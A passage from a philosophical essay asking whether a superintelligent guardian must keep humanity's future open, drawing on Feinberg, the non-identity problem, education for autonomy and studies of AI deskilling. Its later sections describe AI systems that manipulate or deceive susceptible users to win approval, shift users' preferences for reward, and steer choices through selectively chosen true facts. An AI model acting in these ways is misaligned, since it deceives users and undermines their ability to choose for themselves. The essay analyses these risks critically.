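Power plausibly brings a duty of trust even when the powerful party is not a parent. Suppose a bank's mistake gives a stranger control of a child's inheritance. He must not spend it, but he probably has no duty to invest it skilfully. So power alone seems to support a negative duty to leave important options open, while a positive duty to provide schooling or opportunities normally requires something more, such as being the child's parent. A superintelligence that ran the schools, the laboratories and the economy might acquire the positive duty too, because nobody else could provide what people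 needed to become capable of choosing.

A more serious worry is that talk of trust takes the guardian's power for granted. Someone has to decide for an infant, because an infant cannot survive otherwise. Humanity has long made its own decisions, some of them terrible. A superintelligence that took over those decisions uninvited would resemble a regent who deposes a grown king, and the king could object even if the regent ruled well. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same 2025 conference as Hinton, objected along these lines. Boston Global Forum's *Why AI Needs a Radical Rethink* (2025) reports her view that humans must remain in control from the beginning. Li's position is compatible with the argument, which applies only if humans do not remain in control, but a duty to keep options open does not justify anyone in becoming a guardian.

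The claim about power is true of superintelligent care by definition. There might be several superintelligences, and Hinton expects that well-meaning AI mothers would have to restrain any that went wrong, since people could not. Such restraint might make abuse less likely, but it wouldn't remove the duty. Either of two parents with joint custody can have their child sterilised, and each has a duty not to. Most of the difficulty is in identifying the later chooser, and there are three candidates.

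### Adults alive today

Even if a superintelligence stood to adults as adults stand to children, it would demote them by holding their choices in trust. For example, a forty-year-old nurse might want to leave her city and join a religious community in the mountains. If she has an autonomy right to choose her religion, the superintelligence has to let her go now. If she has only a right in trust, it may keep her at home until it judges that she is ready, as long as the community will still be there and willing to take her. It could therefore refuse her the choice by promising to keep it open for later.

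A superintelligence's greater intelligence would not justify treating adults as its wards. Children lack autonomy rights because they cannot yet reason well enough about their own lives, not because their parents are more capable. A brilliant woman of forty has no authority over her slower father of seventy, even if she can accurately predict his mistakes, and the arrival of a superintelligence would not make him any less competent. Some decisions may be beyond any human's competence, such as whether to permit a technology whose risks only a superintelligence can assess. That would be a reason to defer to it on those decisions, but not to treat adults as children in the rest of their lives.

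The right is easier to defend for adults in one respect. Millum objected that Feinberg could not derive a duty towards a child who has decided nothing from the choices of the future adult. Adults have already made many choices, so this objection does not apply to them. But Millum also argued that a right to choose an occupation does not entitle anyone to a particular set of occupations, and that point does apply to adults. If a superintelligence did every job so much better than people that no employer wanted to hire them, a nurse would still be free to work as a nurse if she could find a patient. The superintelligence would not have made her choice for her, but it would have left her with very little to choose.

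Adults can also give their rights away. Suppose nine out of ten vote to hand over government to a superintelligence permanently, and the others soon come to like the result. It is hard to see what any of them could complain about. Their children could complain, because they did not vote, and a parent has no more authority to give away a daughter's vote than her choice of husband. So a duty based only on living adults' rights could disappear within a generation, with the consent of all those adults.

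### People not yet grown and people not yet born

The children alive when a superintelligence takes charge are the easiest case, because no analogy is needed to apply the right to them. They are easy to overlook when all of humanity is being compared to a child. If a six-year-old has a right to an open future, a superintelligence could violate it just as a parent could. She already exists, so there is no puzzle about how she can have rights, and she will be an adult within twelve years. Children in every later generation will, once they exist, have the same claim against any guardian still in power.

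However, the rights of children now alive do not cover every case. Suppose a superintelligence starts an unstoppable process today that will make self-government impossible in two hundred years. Every child now alive will be dead by then. If this wrongs anyone, it wrongs people who do not exist yet.

Feinberg (1974) defended the rights of future people in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, six years before he wrote about an open future. He assumes that human beings will still exist five hundred years from now. He argues that a being can have rights only if it has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it, which includes animals but not rocks. Future people will have interests once they exist, so they have rights that depend on their coming into existence, but this doesn't give them a right to be born. Similarly, a grandmother can leave a house to any grandchildren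 she may have. An executor who burns it down before the first is born has wronged the grandchild who later arrives, but if no grandchild is ever born, the executor has wronged no grandchild.

The usual objection is that people who do not exist cannot have anything, including rights. Griffith (2017), in *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time*, quotes several philosophers who regard this as almost a matter of grammar. Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek apply it to a bomb set to explode in two hundred years. They grant that the bomb would harm many people but argue that planting it violates nobody's rights, because its victims had no rights at the time. Griffith replies with eternalism, the view that past, present and future things are equally real and just exist at different times. On this view, future people have their rights when they live, and other people can have the matching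 duty earlier. Planting the bomb is then part of what violates the victims' rights, even though the victims live later.

Eternalism is a large commitment to take on for a conclusion that most people already accept, and Feinberg's conditional rights may make it unnecessary. Griffith's separation of the time of the duty from the time of the right is still useful, because it rebuts another argument that a guardian could use to its advantage. Richard De George holds that people have a right only to goods available when they are conceived, and Beckerman and Pasek add that nobody can have a right to what no longer exists. In their example, after a child called Billy destroys a toy, another child, Tommy, may deserve compensation but can no longer have a right to that toy. If this held for options, a superintelligence could cancel everyone's claim to a choice by removing the choice early enough.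 Griffith answers that what matters is whether those who have the duty can meet it at the time they have it. A guardian that has not yet closed an option can still leave it open, just as people today can still preserve clean water for later generations.

### The non-identity problem

Griffith sets aside a harder problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. In *Justice Unconceived*, Bruhl (2002) explains it with a small town that has no high school. Its teenagers go to school with teenagers from neighbouring towns, and some later have children with classmates from those towns. If officials had given the town its own school, many of these couples would never have formed. Those that still formed would have conceived at different times, from different eggs and sperm, and so had different children. A minor decision about schools therefore changes who is born, and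 after several generations a major policy changes who makes up the entire population.

Bruhl then adapts a case from Parfit. Suppose people today can choose Depletion, which benefits them very slightly and leaves the world of 2200 polluted and short of resources, or Conservation, which leaves the world of 2200 much like today's. Depletion seems clearly wrong. But the people who live in 2200 after Depletion would never have existed under Conservation, and their lives are still worth living, so the policy made none of them worse off. If an act is wrong only when it makes someone worse off, Depletion is not wrong.

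A superintelligence would affect births far more than a school board does. Suppose that in 2050 it imposes a constitution that nobody can ever amend, and that Leila is born under it in 2190. She wants to change how her society governs itself but can't. Had the superintelligence left the constitution open to amendment, different couples would have met, and different people would be alive in 2190 instead of her. Leila therefore can't claim that the superintelligence took away an option she would otherwise have had, though the six-year-olds of 2050 can, because they existed before the decision.

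One answer is that an act can violate people's rights without making them worse off. In a well-known example by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a couple conceive a child only because a rich man has paid them to produce a slave. The child would not have existed without the bargain and may be glad to be alive, but few people would conclude that the bargain does the child no wrong. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational Moral Inequality and the Long-Term Future*, gives a theory that would fit this judgment. Floris holds that people in the distant future already have some moral status as "expected persons", meaning persons sufficiently likely to exist. To wrong them is to ignore their claims on present decisions, whether or not anyone ends up worse off. On a view like this, a superintelligence in 2050 would have a duty to whoever will live in 2190, and it would violate that duty by locking the constitution.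 Leila could complain as one of the people owed that duty. This application extends Floris's argument, which is mainly about climate change and how people who do not yet exist can have rights.

This is more convincing when the lost option matters more. Slavery is so bad that it seems wrong regardless of who would otherwise have existed. The case is less clear for an otherwise excellent constitution that can't be amended. Someone who shares Parfit's doubts could reasonably say that Leila has no personal complaint, though the superintelligence may have acted badly in a more impersonal way.

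Another answer to the non-identity problem applies to a superintelligence but not to Bruhl's polluters. The people who chose Depletion will be dead in 2200, but a superintelligence might still be in power. If it could restore Leila's ability to amend the constitution and declines to, it is choosing to leave a woman who already exists without that option, so the non-identity problem is irrelevant to that decision. For a guardian that outlives its wards, the problem therefore covers only what the guardian can no longer undo. That includes some of the most important cases, such as the bomb, but it includes the permanent constitution only if the superintelligence has also made itself unable to change it.

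Floris thinks expected future people have weaker rights than existing people, other things being equal, because being a person matters more than being likely to become one. By contrast, if a rescuer can save only one of two people from a sinking boat, both have equally strong rights and the rescuer should toss a coin. Future people's rights sometimes outweigh those of existing people, though. In Floris's example, we wrong people living two thousand years from now if we secure trivial benefits for people today instead of protecting those future people against the worst of climate change. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence might be justified in closing off an option for later generations to save the lives of people now, but not to spare people now an inconvenience.

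### Humanity as a whole

The phrase "humanity's future" suggests a different holder of the right, humanity itself, which would be growing up much as a child does. A child remains the same person as she becomes an adult, with a will of her own and a single life that can go well or badly. For humanity to have its own right in trust, it would need something similar.

Ord admits that humanity is "not a coherent agent", since its members disagree deeply and compete constantly. He replies that this is true of every collective agent, and that people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. But a company has a board to decide what it does, and a country usually has a government, while humanity has no comparable body. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, considers whether humanity could count as an autonomous agent, which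 would require it to control its actions through rational reflection and its own choices. He questions whether it can do this now, because the world is a semi-anarchic system of states. But he cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as signs that humanity can sometimes act together, and thinks it might become autonomous later.

This seems to support the comparison with a child, who also lacks autonomy now and will have it later. However, Sandberg suggests that aligned artificial intelligence might be part of an autonomous humanity, or even coordinate it. Parents shape a child's dispositions too, but the child has some temperament of their own before the parents begin. If a superintelligence built the institutions through which humanity first acquired a will, it would be creating the agent whose choices it was supposed to protect, and it could easily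 create one that approved of everything it had done.

Even if humanity had a will, that would not be enough to give it rights. Sandberg points out that a civilisation does not obviously have experiences, and that it is hard to imagine one suffering while all its members do fine. He thinks it might still be a moral agent, able to act rightly or wrongly. *The Claims of Animals and the Needs of Strangers* also treats the human species as an organised body capable of collective action, but one against which animals and people in need hold rights. So a group may have duties without anyone having duties to it. Feinberg's own test gives the same result, and in 1974 he denied that whole species have rights. His view supports the rights of future people, but gives little support to the idea that humanity as such holds a right in trust.

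The best reply is that some groups do seem to have rights as groups. International law recognises a right of peoples to self-determination, and a conqueror who treated every Estonian well while abolishing Estonia would seem to wrong Estonians as a people as well as individually. But such rights are most plausible when a people has a shared history and institutions through which it can refuse. Humanity as a whole also has no clear claim to such a right, since its many peoples want different things. A superintelligence that held the future in trust for "humanity" would have to decide whose wishes counted as humanity's, which would give it a great deal of discretion for a trustee.

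Treating humanity's right as shorthand for the rights of its members seems to lose nothing important, provided these include rights over decisions that people can only make together. For example, an adult can't adopt a constitution alone but can have a right to an equal say in whether to change one. A child would then have a right in trust that no one make her future vote meaningless by permanently settling the questions she would have voted on.

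People who lose the vote usually regard this as more than a tiny loss, even in a large country where their own vote would never have decided an election. They object to being ruled by someone they cannot remove. A superintelligence that made its constitution permanent would put every later person in that position. A critic could object that a child who loses one vote among billions loses almost nothing. That would be right if the vote mattered only for its chance of changing the result, but the child would also be ruled by something no one could remove, and it would be odd to call that loss negligible because so many people shared it.

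### Who would have the duty?

In an expanded version of his 1974 paper, *The Rights of Animals and Future Generations*, Feinberg defines a right as a claim to something and against someone, and notes that in familiar cases the other party is a competent adult human, acting either privately or as an office-holder. A superintelligence is not human, which may not matter if it understands moral reasons and can act on them. But some philosophers think duties require more. Sandberg quotes Ben Kuipers, who argues that a corporation has no conscience because it cannot feel pain, fear, shame or guilt, and the same could be true of a machine. Sandberg thinks that patterns in a corporation's conduct can make it callous or socially aware even if it feels nothing. Nobody knows which description would fit a superintelligence, so it would be unwise to let the whole duty depend on the answer.

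The builders of a superintelligence would be competent adult humans, so they would have a duty whatever the machine turned out to be. A father who leaves his daughter with a guardian he knows will marry her off at twelve violates her right in trust, even if he dies before the wedding. Griffith's account explains how this duty could extend to people not yet born, because the builders have the duty when they act and the people they affect have the right when they live. The builders may mean well, but they are otherwise in the position of someone who plants a bomb that harms people born later.

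Griffith and Floris would disagree about builders who are careless but lucky. Suppose a company releases a superintelligence without checking whether people will still be able to change their government, and it turns out that they can. On Griffith's view, later people apparently keep everything they had a right to, so the company has not violated their rights. Floris thinks the wrong takes place when the decision is made. If today's people do nothing about climate change and a generation a century from now solves the problem, today's people have still wronged those who would have suffered. On this view, the careless company has also wronged later people. Floris's view seems better suited to this case, because Hinton's remark about firing one's mother suggests that the builders may be unable to correct their work after release. A duty would be little use to them if they could find out only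 afterwards whether they had violated it.

Moving the duty to the builders changes what it requires, because they cannot decide case by case which options to leave open in 2190. The duty instead applies to their decisions about what the superintelligence will treat as harm, whether it can make its own arrangements permanent, and whether to build it at all. Governments that license or fund the work would share the duty, as would anyone else able to stop it. Even if a superintelligence can have duties too, the builders keep theirs, just as a parent who hires a competent babysitter is still responsible for having chosen her.

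The strongest version of the argument, then, gives rights in trust to the people who cannot yet choose, rather than treating humanity as a child. These people are today's children and later generations, if they come to exist. Living adults keep the autonomy rights they already have. The builders of the superintelligence, and the superintelligence itself if it can have duties, would have to leave these future choosers a real choice in each important part of their own lives and an equal say in decisions they can only make together. As in the moderate reading, someone still has to decide which choices are important. The argument is also weaker for distant generations than for the next one, because extending it to them requires an answer to the non-identity problem. But even without that answer, a guardian that respected the claims of every child alive at any given time would have very little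 room to close humanity's future for good.

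## Can people stay able to choose for themselves under superintelligent care?

A guardian can leave every option open and still determine what its wards choose, if it shapes what they want. A superintelligence might let people amend their constitution at any time, but raise each generation to be so fond of it that nobody ever proposes an amendment. Or it might govern so well that people forget how to govern themselves and are afraid to try. Neither approach removes any options, so an open future also requires that people's preferences are in some sense their own and that they are capable of acting on them.

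### Feinberg's puzzle about upbringing

Feinberg noticed the difficulty about preferences in ordinary families. Guardians save a child's choices for the adult she will become, but that adult gets some of her tastes, convictions and character from them. As Feinberg states the puzzle, in a passage Murdoch quotes, an adult who determines her own life must already have a self that does the determining. She cannot have made that self alone, because she would have needed an earlier self to make it, and so on without end. Self-fulfilment is circular in a similar way. Parents try to develop the interests that will make a child's life go well, but those depend partly on which interests the parents create. A mother who wonders whether music would fulfil her son can't treat the answer as a settled fact about him, because ten years of lessons may turn him into someone whom music fulfils.

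Feinberg answered that both versions exaggerate. Heredity and early surroundings give a baby a certain bent before anyone has thought about her education, and she doesn't need a finished character before she can decide anything. Parents who care about her autonomy will respect that bent, and she will help shape herself from then on, a little at two and a good deal at fifteen. On this view, an adult's choice is her own if she had a large and growing share in shaping the person who makes it. Murdoch adds that parents who discourage a child's early bent and all influences but their own may instead shrink her share at each stage.

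Millum thinks this is poor guidance for parents. Most people would criticise a couple who left their daughter's moral sentiments unshaped so that she could form her own character. A lazy child benefits from exercise and a shy one from practising social skills, whatever their inclinations. These examples are reasons not to follow a child's inclinations wherever they lead, but they are weaker reasons to reject the idea that the child's share should grow. A shy boy whose parents push him to socialise at seven may have more say over his life at twenty, because he can choose whether to go to a party without fear keeping him at home.

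Millum's deeper objection is that a right in trust can cover only what an adult's autonomy rights will cover, and adults have no right that others leave their preferences alone. A friend who talks you into liking opera has not wronged you. So shaping a child's preferences cannot violate her adult rights in advance, and the right to an open future should have no bearing on it. Millum accepts that some methods of changing preferences are wrong, for children and adults alike. Parents who brainwashed their daughter until she could not think for herself would wrong her by stunting her capacity for autonomy. If he is right, whether a superintelligence may shape what people want depends largely on how it does so.

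### The paradox of educating for autonomy

Philosophers of education face a puzzle much like Feinberg's. Abdullayeva (2020), in *Educating for Autonomy*, says that an autonomous person needs both competence, roughly the ability to reason and to assess herself, and authenticity, meaning that the beliefs and desires she reasons from are hers. In B.F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, people may choose anything they like, but childhood conditioning has made them like only what they can have. They could reason perfectly well and still lack authenticity. Education seems to threaten both conditions, because small children learn largely by habit, before they can follow reasons, and what they learn comes from adults.

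The philosopher Richard Peters replied that some habits are intelligent. Someone who always takes off her shoes at the door can understand that this keeps the floor clean, and can adapt the rule when the floor is already filthy. Abdullayeva objects that this explains competence but not authenticity, since parents instil intelligent habits as well as blind ones. Robert Noggle suggested counting a child's first attitudes as authentic wherever they came from, because nobody can create herself from nothing. Abdullayeva answers with the example of Olivia, whose harsh upbringing has left her with a desire to submit that she cannot get rid of. It would be odd to call that desire authentic just because it came first.

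Her own solution is that educators need not worry about where a child's desires came from as long as they secure the child's right to an open future, because a person with an open future will be able to make authentic choices. Olivia's upbringing fails because it leaves her no option except a submissive life.

This is a sensible test for a school, and it avoids the search for an untouched true self, which probably does not exist. But as an answer to Feinberg, it risks being circular. He needed an account of which choices are the adult's own to explain what an open future protects, and Abdullayeva uses the open future to explain which choices those are. The circularity matters little when a bad upbringing removes options, as Olivia's did, but the test does not help if every option remains.

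### A guardian that can predict the effect of every word

Suppose a superintelligence wants a girl called Noor to become a doctor. It teaches her well, forbids nothing and keeps every other career available. It also knows how each remark will affect her. It tells her a certain story when she is six, introduces her to a kind surgeon when she is nine, and mentions at thirteen, truthfully, that she has steady hands. At eighteen she chooses medicine, gives excellent reasons and is happy with her choice. She passes Abdullayeva's test, because she could have become an engineer if she had wanted to. Ambitious parents often try to do the same, and most people do not think they have taken away their children's ability to choose.

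But parents' plans often fail. The child finds the surgeon dull or meets an inspiring physics teacher, and a daughter with a different temperament would have ended up in a different career. If Noor had been squeamish or bored by science, her guardian would have found other stories and introductions, and she would still have become a doctor. This suggests a way to make Feinberg's "share" more exact, though he did not put it this way. We could hold the guardian's aim constant and ask how much the outcome would have changed if the child had been different. Noor's would hardly have changed, while most children's would have changed a great deal.

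Predicting a child's future is harmless by itself. A grandmother who can tell that Noor will become a doctor doesn't make her become one. But a guardian that talks to Noor and foresees the results seems to choose her future whether it wants to or not, and its silence would have foreseeable results too. Probably the best it can do is stop choosing its words for their effect on what she will eventually want. It could answer her questions and teach her what any child needs, ignoring its forecast of her career when deciding what to say, much as an examiner marks papers without looking at the names.

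Feinberg wrote that an ideally neutral state would let "the largest and most random possible assortment of influences" work on a child. This makes more sense for a guardian with perfect foresight than for human parents, because friends, strangers and accidents that the guardian has not arranged would give the child's own inclinations a chance to affect the outcome. The guardian would presumably still keep out the cruellest influences and so shape the child a little, which Feinberg's answer allows.

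### Reasons, and influences that bypass judgment

Millum's examples suggest that acceptable methods of influence work through a person's own judgement, while unacceptable ones bypass it. It would be wrong to hypnotise a man without his consent so that he stops wanting whisky, but not to explain the evidence that links heavy drinking to cancer, even if he ends up drinking equally little. The explanation works because he judges the reasons to be good. Similarly, a car dealer may show how a model fits the customer's needs, but should not use covert techniques to trigger automatic responses. Such techniques work whatever the merits of the car, and usually stop working once the customer notices them. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes a softer way to bypass judgement, which AI systems can use without a single false statement. It explains that a warm tone, a well-chosen order of presentation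 and gentle repetition can make a decision feel like the user's own, and that people do not defend themselves against pressure they experience as care.

A school curriculum influences children in ways they mostly cannot yet assess. Seven-year-olds do not weigh the reasons for learning to read, or for learning their own country's history before anyone else's. This can be justified because the assessment comes later. The syllabus is public, parents and teachers argue over it, and a good school gives its pupils the means to criticise what it taught them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, describes all child-rearing as passing on values to people who can change or reject them. But a superintelligence could write a curriculum of ordinary-looking lessons, with each story selected so that nobody ever thought to criticise what they were taught,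 and parents who read the syllabus would find nothing to object to.

People who consult a personal adviser are asking to be influenced. Consider the forty-year-old nurse who is thinking of joining a religious community in the mountains. A friend who knows that she gets lonely in winter will give her better advice than a stranger would, but can also manipulate her more easily. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves a user's wishes towards its own ends while seeming only to serve them. A benevolent adviser could do this too, by moving the nurse's wishes towards what it thought was good for her. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence users, often because they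 wanted to decide for themselves.

An adviser can do more, without overstepping, for someone who is already trying to change. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) asks how adults can give themselves new values. If the new values follow from the old ones, nothing has really changed, and if they don't, the change seems to be something that happened to the person. Callard's solution is that people's efforts to change can depend on the value they are trying to acquire. A man who sits through concerts he does not yet enjoy, because he suspects there is something in them, is already guided by a love of music that he has only begun to acquire. An adviser that helps him to listen is helping with his project, whereas one that made him love music because it had calculated that music lovers live longer would be pursuing a project of its own.

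Suppose the nurse has an adviser that knows which true facts would change her mind. She will stay in the city if it mentions that three members left the community last winter, but she will go if it mentions instead that her closest colleague is about to retire. Both facts are relevant, and she weighs whichever one she hears sensibly and could defend her conclusion to anybody. The adviser doesn't bypass her judgment, but it still decides the outcome because it picks the fact that will lead her to a particular choice.

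So distinguishing reasons from tricks is necessary but not sufficient, because an adviser also chooses which reasons to give. An honest adviser would tell the nurse about the people who left, whichever way the news would push her. A reasonable test is whether the adviser would have said the same thing if it had expected the opposite effect. The nurse can't apply this test from a single conversation. Someone would have to examine how the adviser selects what it says, or compare the advice it gives to many people.

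Current AI systems already persuade people, mainly by giving them information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 77,000 British adults who discussed political issues with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. These models were therefore very different from the nurse's adviser, which needs very few facts and no falsehoods.

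Even an honest adviser has to leave things out and choose what to say first. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although each figure implies the other. An adviser can give both figures, explain what it has left out and suggest asking someone else. This would make its influence easier to notice and resist, though it would not make the adviser neutral.

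### Systems that alter the preferences they serve

An AI system may start to shape people's wishes without anyone intending it, simply because its training rewards the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem mathematically. Engineers often define a system's task with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and train the system to get the highest total score. They usually treat the function as fixed. In the paper, it varies with the person's state of mind, written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change θ. The same action can then score well under one state of mind and badly under another, so designers have to decide which one to use for scoring.

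In their simplest example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob at first scores seeing them at −100. But exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores them at +100. Suppose the designers let Bob judge each step by the preferences he has at that step. Over *H* steps, the system maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} R(a_k;\, \theta_k)$$

where *a* with the subscript *k* is the system's action at step *k*, θ with the same subscript is Bob's state of mind at that step, and *R* is the score he then gives the action. Over ten steps, the system loses 100 points on the first exposure and gains 900 on the other nine. It comes out 800 ahead by making Bob into someone he did not want to be. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time follow roughly this rule. A superintelligence that aimed to keep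 people pleased from day to day would have the same incentive and far better means.

Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences, with θ at step 1 replacing θ at step *k*, removes the reward for converting him. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will keep feeding him conspiracy theories, even though he would return to his natural state if left alone. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a man called Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then encourages those patterns when he might otherwise have come to question them. Applied to a whole society, the same rule would hold people in 2190 to what their ancestors valued in 2050.

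Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either rewarded influence that people might not want or was so cautious that the best action in many settings was to do nothing. The researchers also point out that the numbers in the conspiracy theory example could describe influence that seems welcome, such as piano lessons that Bob hates at first and later loves. This supports Millum's emphasis on method, because how the change comes about makes one case education and the other corruption, and the scores leave that out.

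Later experiments suggest that the incentive is real. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate or deceive users to get it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, models learned to target them and behave properly with the rest. Because the users were simulated, the experiment cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use. It does show that a system could pass a test of its average behaviour while manipulating the few people least able to resist.

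Kanwal and Tran propose regulating how people's preferences change over time. They want the changes to be coherent, grounded in good information, protected against manipulation, empowering, and endorsed by the person on reflection. Endorsement is the easiest of these to manufacture. In another of Carroll's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, and she ends up eating badly, feeling no guilt and approving of the process. Her approval is sincere, but the assistant produced it. A more informative test would be whether the earlier Alice would have agreed to the method had she known it in advance. Even this test can't be an absolute rule, since a prejudiced man might refuse in advance to hear evidence that would change his mind.

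### Care that leaves people capable

Someone whose preferences are entirely her own may still be unable to act on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls one version of this danger enfeeblement. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) quotes his image of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", who have handed over so much work that they no longer know how to maintain their own civilisation. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each task people hand over saves them effort, and they discover the loss only when they want the task back. The weak reading of the right protects only the capacity to choose, so it would be violated if people lost the ability to make up their own minds, but not if they forgot how to run power stations and could still think for themselves.

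In *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* (2023), Gopnik describes care as a relationship between unequals. The carer uses abilities or resources that the other person lacks to help that person pursue their own goals, even where those conflict with the carer's. A parent's task is to turn someone who can't make decisions into someone who can. *The cognitive science of caregiving*, a 2025 symposium by Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, distinguishes this kind of care from simply promoting someone's good or giving people what they want. A superintelligence that gave people whatever they asked for would be generous, but it would not make them more able to get things for themselves.

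Max Kleiman-Weiner's contribution to the symposium is a model with two periods. A carer and a learner interact in the first, and the learner acts alone in the second. The carer tries to maximise how well the learner does in the second. This aim explains why good carers hold back help and permit manageable risks. For example, if a father always ties his son's shoes, mornings are easier, but the boy can't tie them himself at school.

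The model depends on the carer eventually leaving. If a superintelligence expected to stay forever, the second period would never come, so preparing people for it would be no reason to teach them anything. If the superintelligence also counted only welfare, it could consistently let every human skill lapse. The reason to teach people would have to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from their claim to be able to manage without the superintelligence if they ever choose to.

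Brian Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, applies Gopnik's kind of care to AI. Designers first wrote machines' goals themselves, then built systems that infer a person's goals from their behavior, and later systems that learn from people's judgments of which of two results is better. Christian sees this as a gradual approach to a caring relationship, because the more capable party increasingly adopts the other's goals. But he thinks adopting someone's goals falls well short of care. In E.M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in small rooms where a Machine meets their needs, and they have lost the ability to comfort one another. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), a father removes an automatic picture painter so that his son will learn to paint, and the boy complains that he only wants to look, listen and smell. Christian concludes that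 true care must empower people to care for each other and "to no longer need care".

He accepts that care near the end of life cannot aim at independence in the same way, so the main disagreement with Hinton is about which kind of care humanity needs. Hinton compared humanity to a child who will never be as clever as its mother. But even if people could never match a superintelligence, they might still be able to run their own affairs adequately, as they did before it existed.

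Rousse thinks Russell's diagnosis is too narrow. Losing know-how matters, he says, but the worse danger is that people will become too uninvolved in the world for anything to matter to them. He breaks caring down into four skills that need practice. Receptivity is being struck by something's importance. Articulation is turning a vague unease into words that others can share. Commitment under uncertainty is staking yourself on something that may fail. Coordination is making requests and promises, keeping those promises, and repairing things when somebody breaks one.

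A woman notices that the river near her house smells wrong. She puts her worry into words, gives up her Saturdays to a campaign that may fail, and persuades her neighbours to share the work. A good superintelligence would have cleaned the river before she noticed, and she would have used none of these four skills. The example illustrates Rousse's point, but also the harm of taking it too far. Children swim in that river, and nobody should let them get ill so that adults can practise organising. A guardian might reasonably deal with the poison at once and leave the footpath, the festival and the plans for a new bridge to the residents, even if they handle them badly.

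Rousse argues for the four skills but doesn't measure them. He also admits that caring in this sense is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business too. The skills are better understood as what people need to choose in earnest than as a guarantee that they will choose well.

### Evidence from current systems

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. It compared examinations done *without* AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors had done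 more than 2,000 examinations each, so such a quick fall is surprising. But the study was observational, and the patients or the workload may have differed between the two periods, so AI may not have caused the whole drop.

Randomised studies of learners avoid that problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50 per cent on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67 per cent for those without the assistant. How programmers used the assistant seemed to matter, since those who asked it to explain things did much better than those who had it write the code.

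The design of the tool matters too. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more in practice sessions than students with none, but did 17 per cent worse in an exam where nobody had help. Other students used a version that, instead of answers, gave hints prepared with teachers. They improved even more in practice and did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI. These results are encouraging because they suggest that an AI helper can largely preserve people's abilities, though only if it is designed to do that as well as get the work done.

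Human carers also have trouble striking this balance. In the 2025 symposium, Reut Shachnai and Julia Leonard report data from more than 400 American parents and their preschool children. Whether parents took over a task depended on how capable they thought the child was and how much they valued the child's own effort. They often misjudged both, and so stepped in unnecessarily. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at judging what people can do, but it would need more than intelligence to know how much their own efforts are worth.

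The largest body of evidence on judgment and values comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. The potential for distortion was severe in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments, and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder forms were much more common. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, and users apparently sent them word for word. The rates rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why.

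These figures describe a potential for harm, since the classifiers had access only to the conversations and not to the rest of the users' lives. A person who sends a scripted apology may have meant every word. It is more troubling that users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, although approval fell when they seemed to have acted on Claude's judgment and regretted it. *Situating Vulnerability* argues that consent on the surface is no evidence of autonomy, and these ratings support that. A superintelligence that relied on people's approval to judge whether it was weakening them would probably be wrong.

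None of these studies can establish that superintelligent care would enfeeble people. They concern systems far weaker than a superintelligence, and most of those systems were not designed with protecting human skill as a main aim. The hint-giving mathematics tutor was, and a superintelligence with the same aim might do far better. But the studies may also understate the danger. A doctor who loses some skill at finding adenomas still settles disagreements with her husband, decides how to vote and plans her holidays without the AI, whereas a superintelligence could help with all of these at once. The Polish comparison was also possible only because the doctors had trained before the AI arrived. A doctor who trained with it from her first day would have no earlier record to compare with, and after a generation there might be no doctors left who had trained without it.

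## How could the openness of humanity's future be measured?

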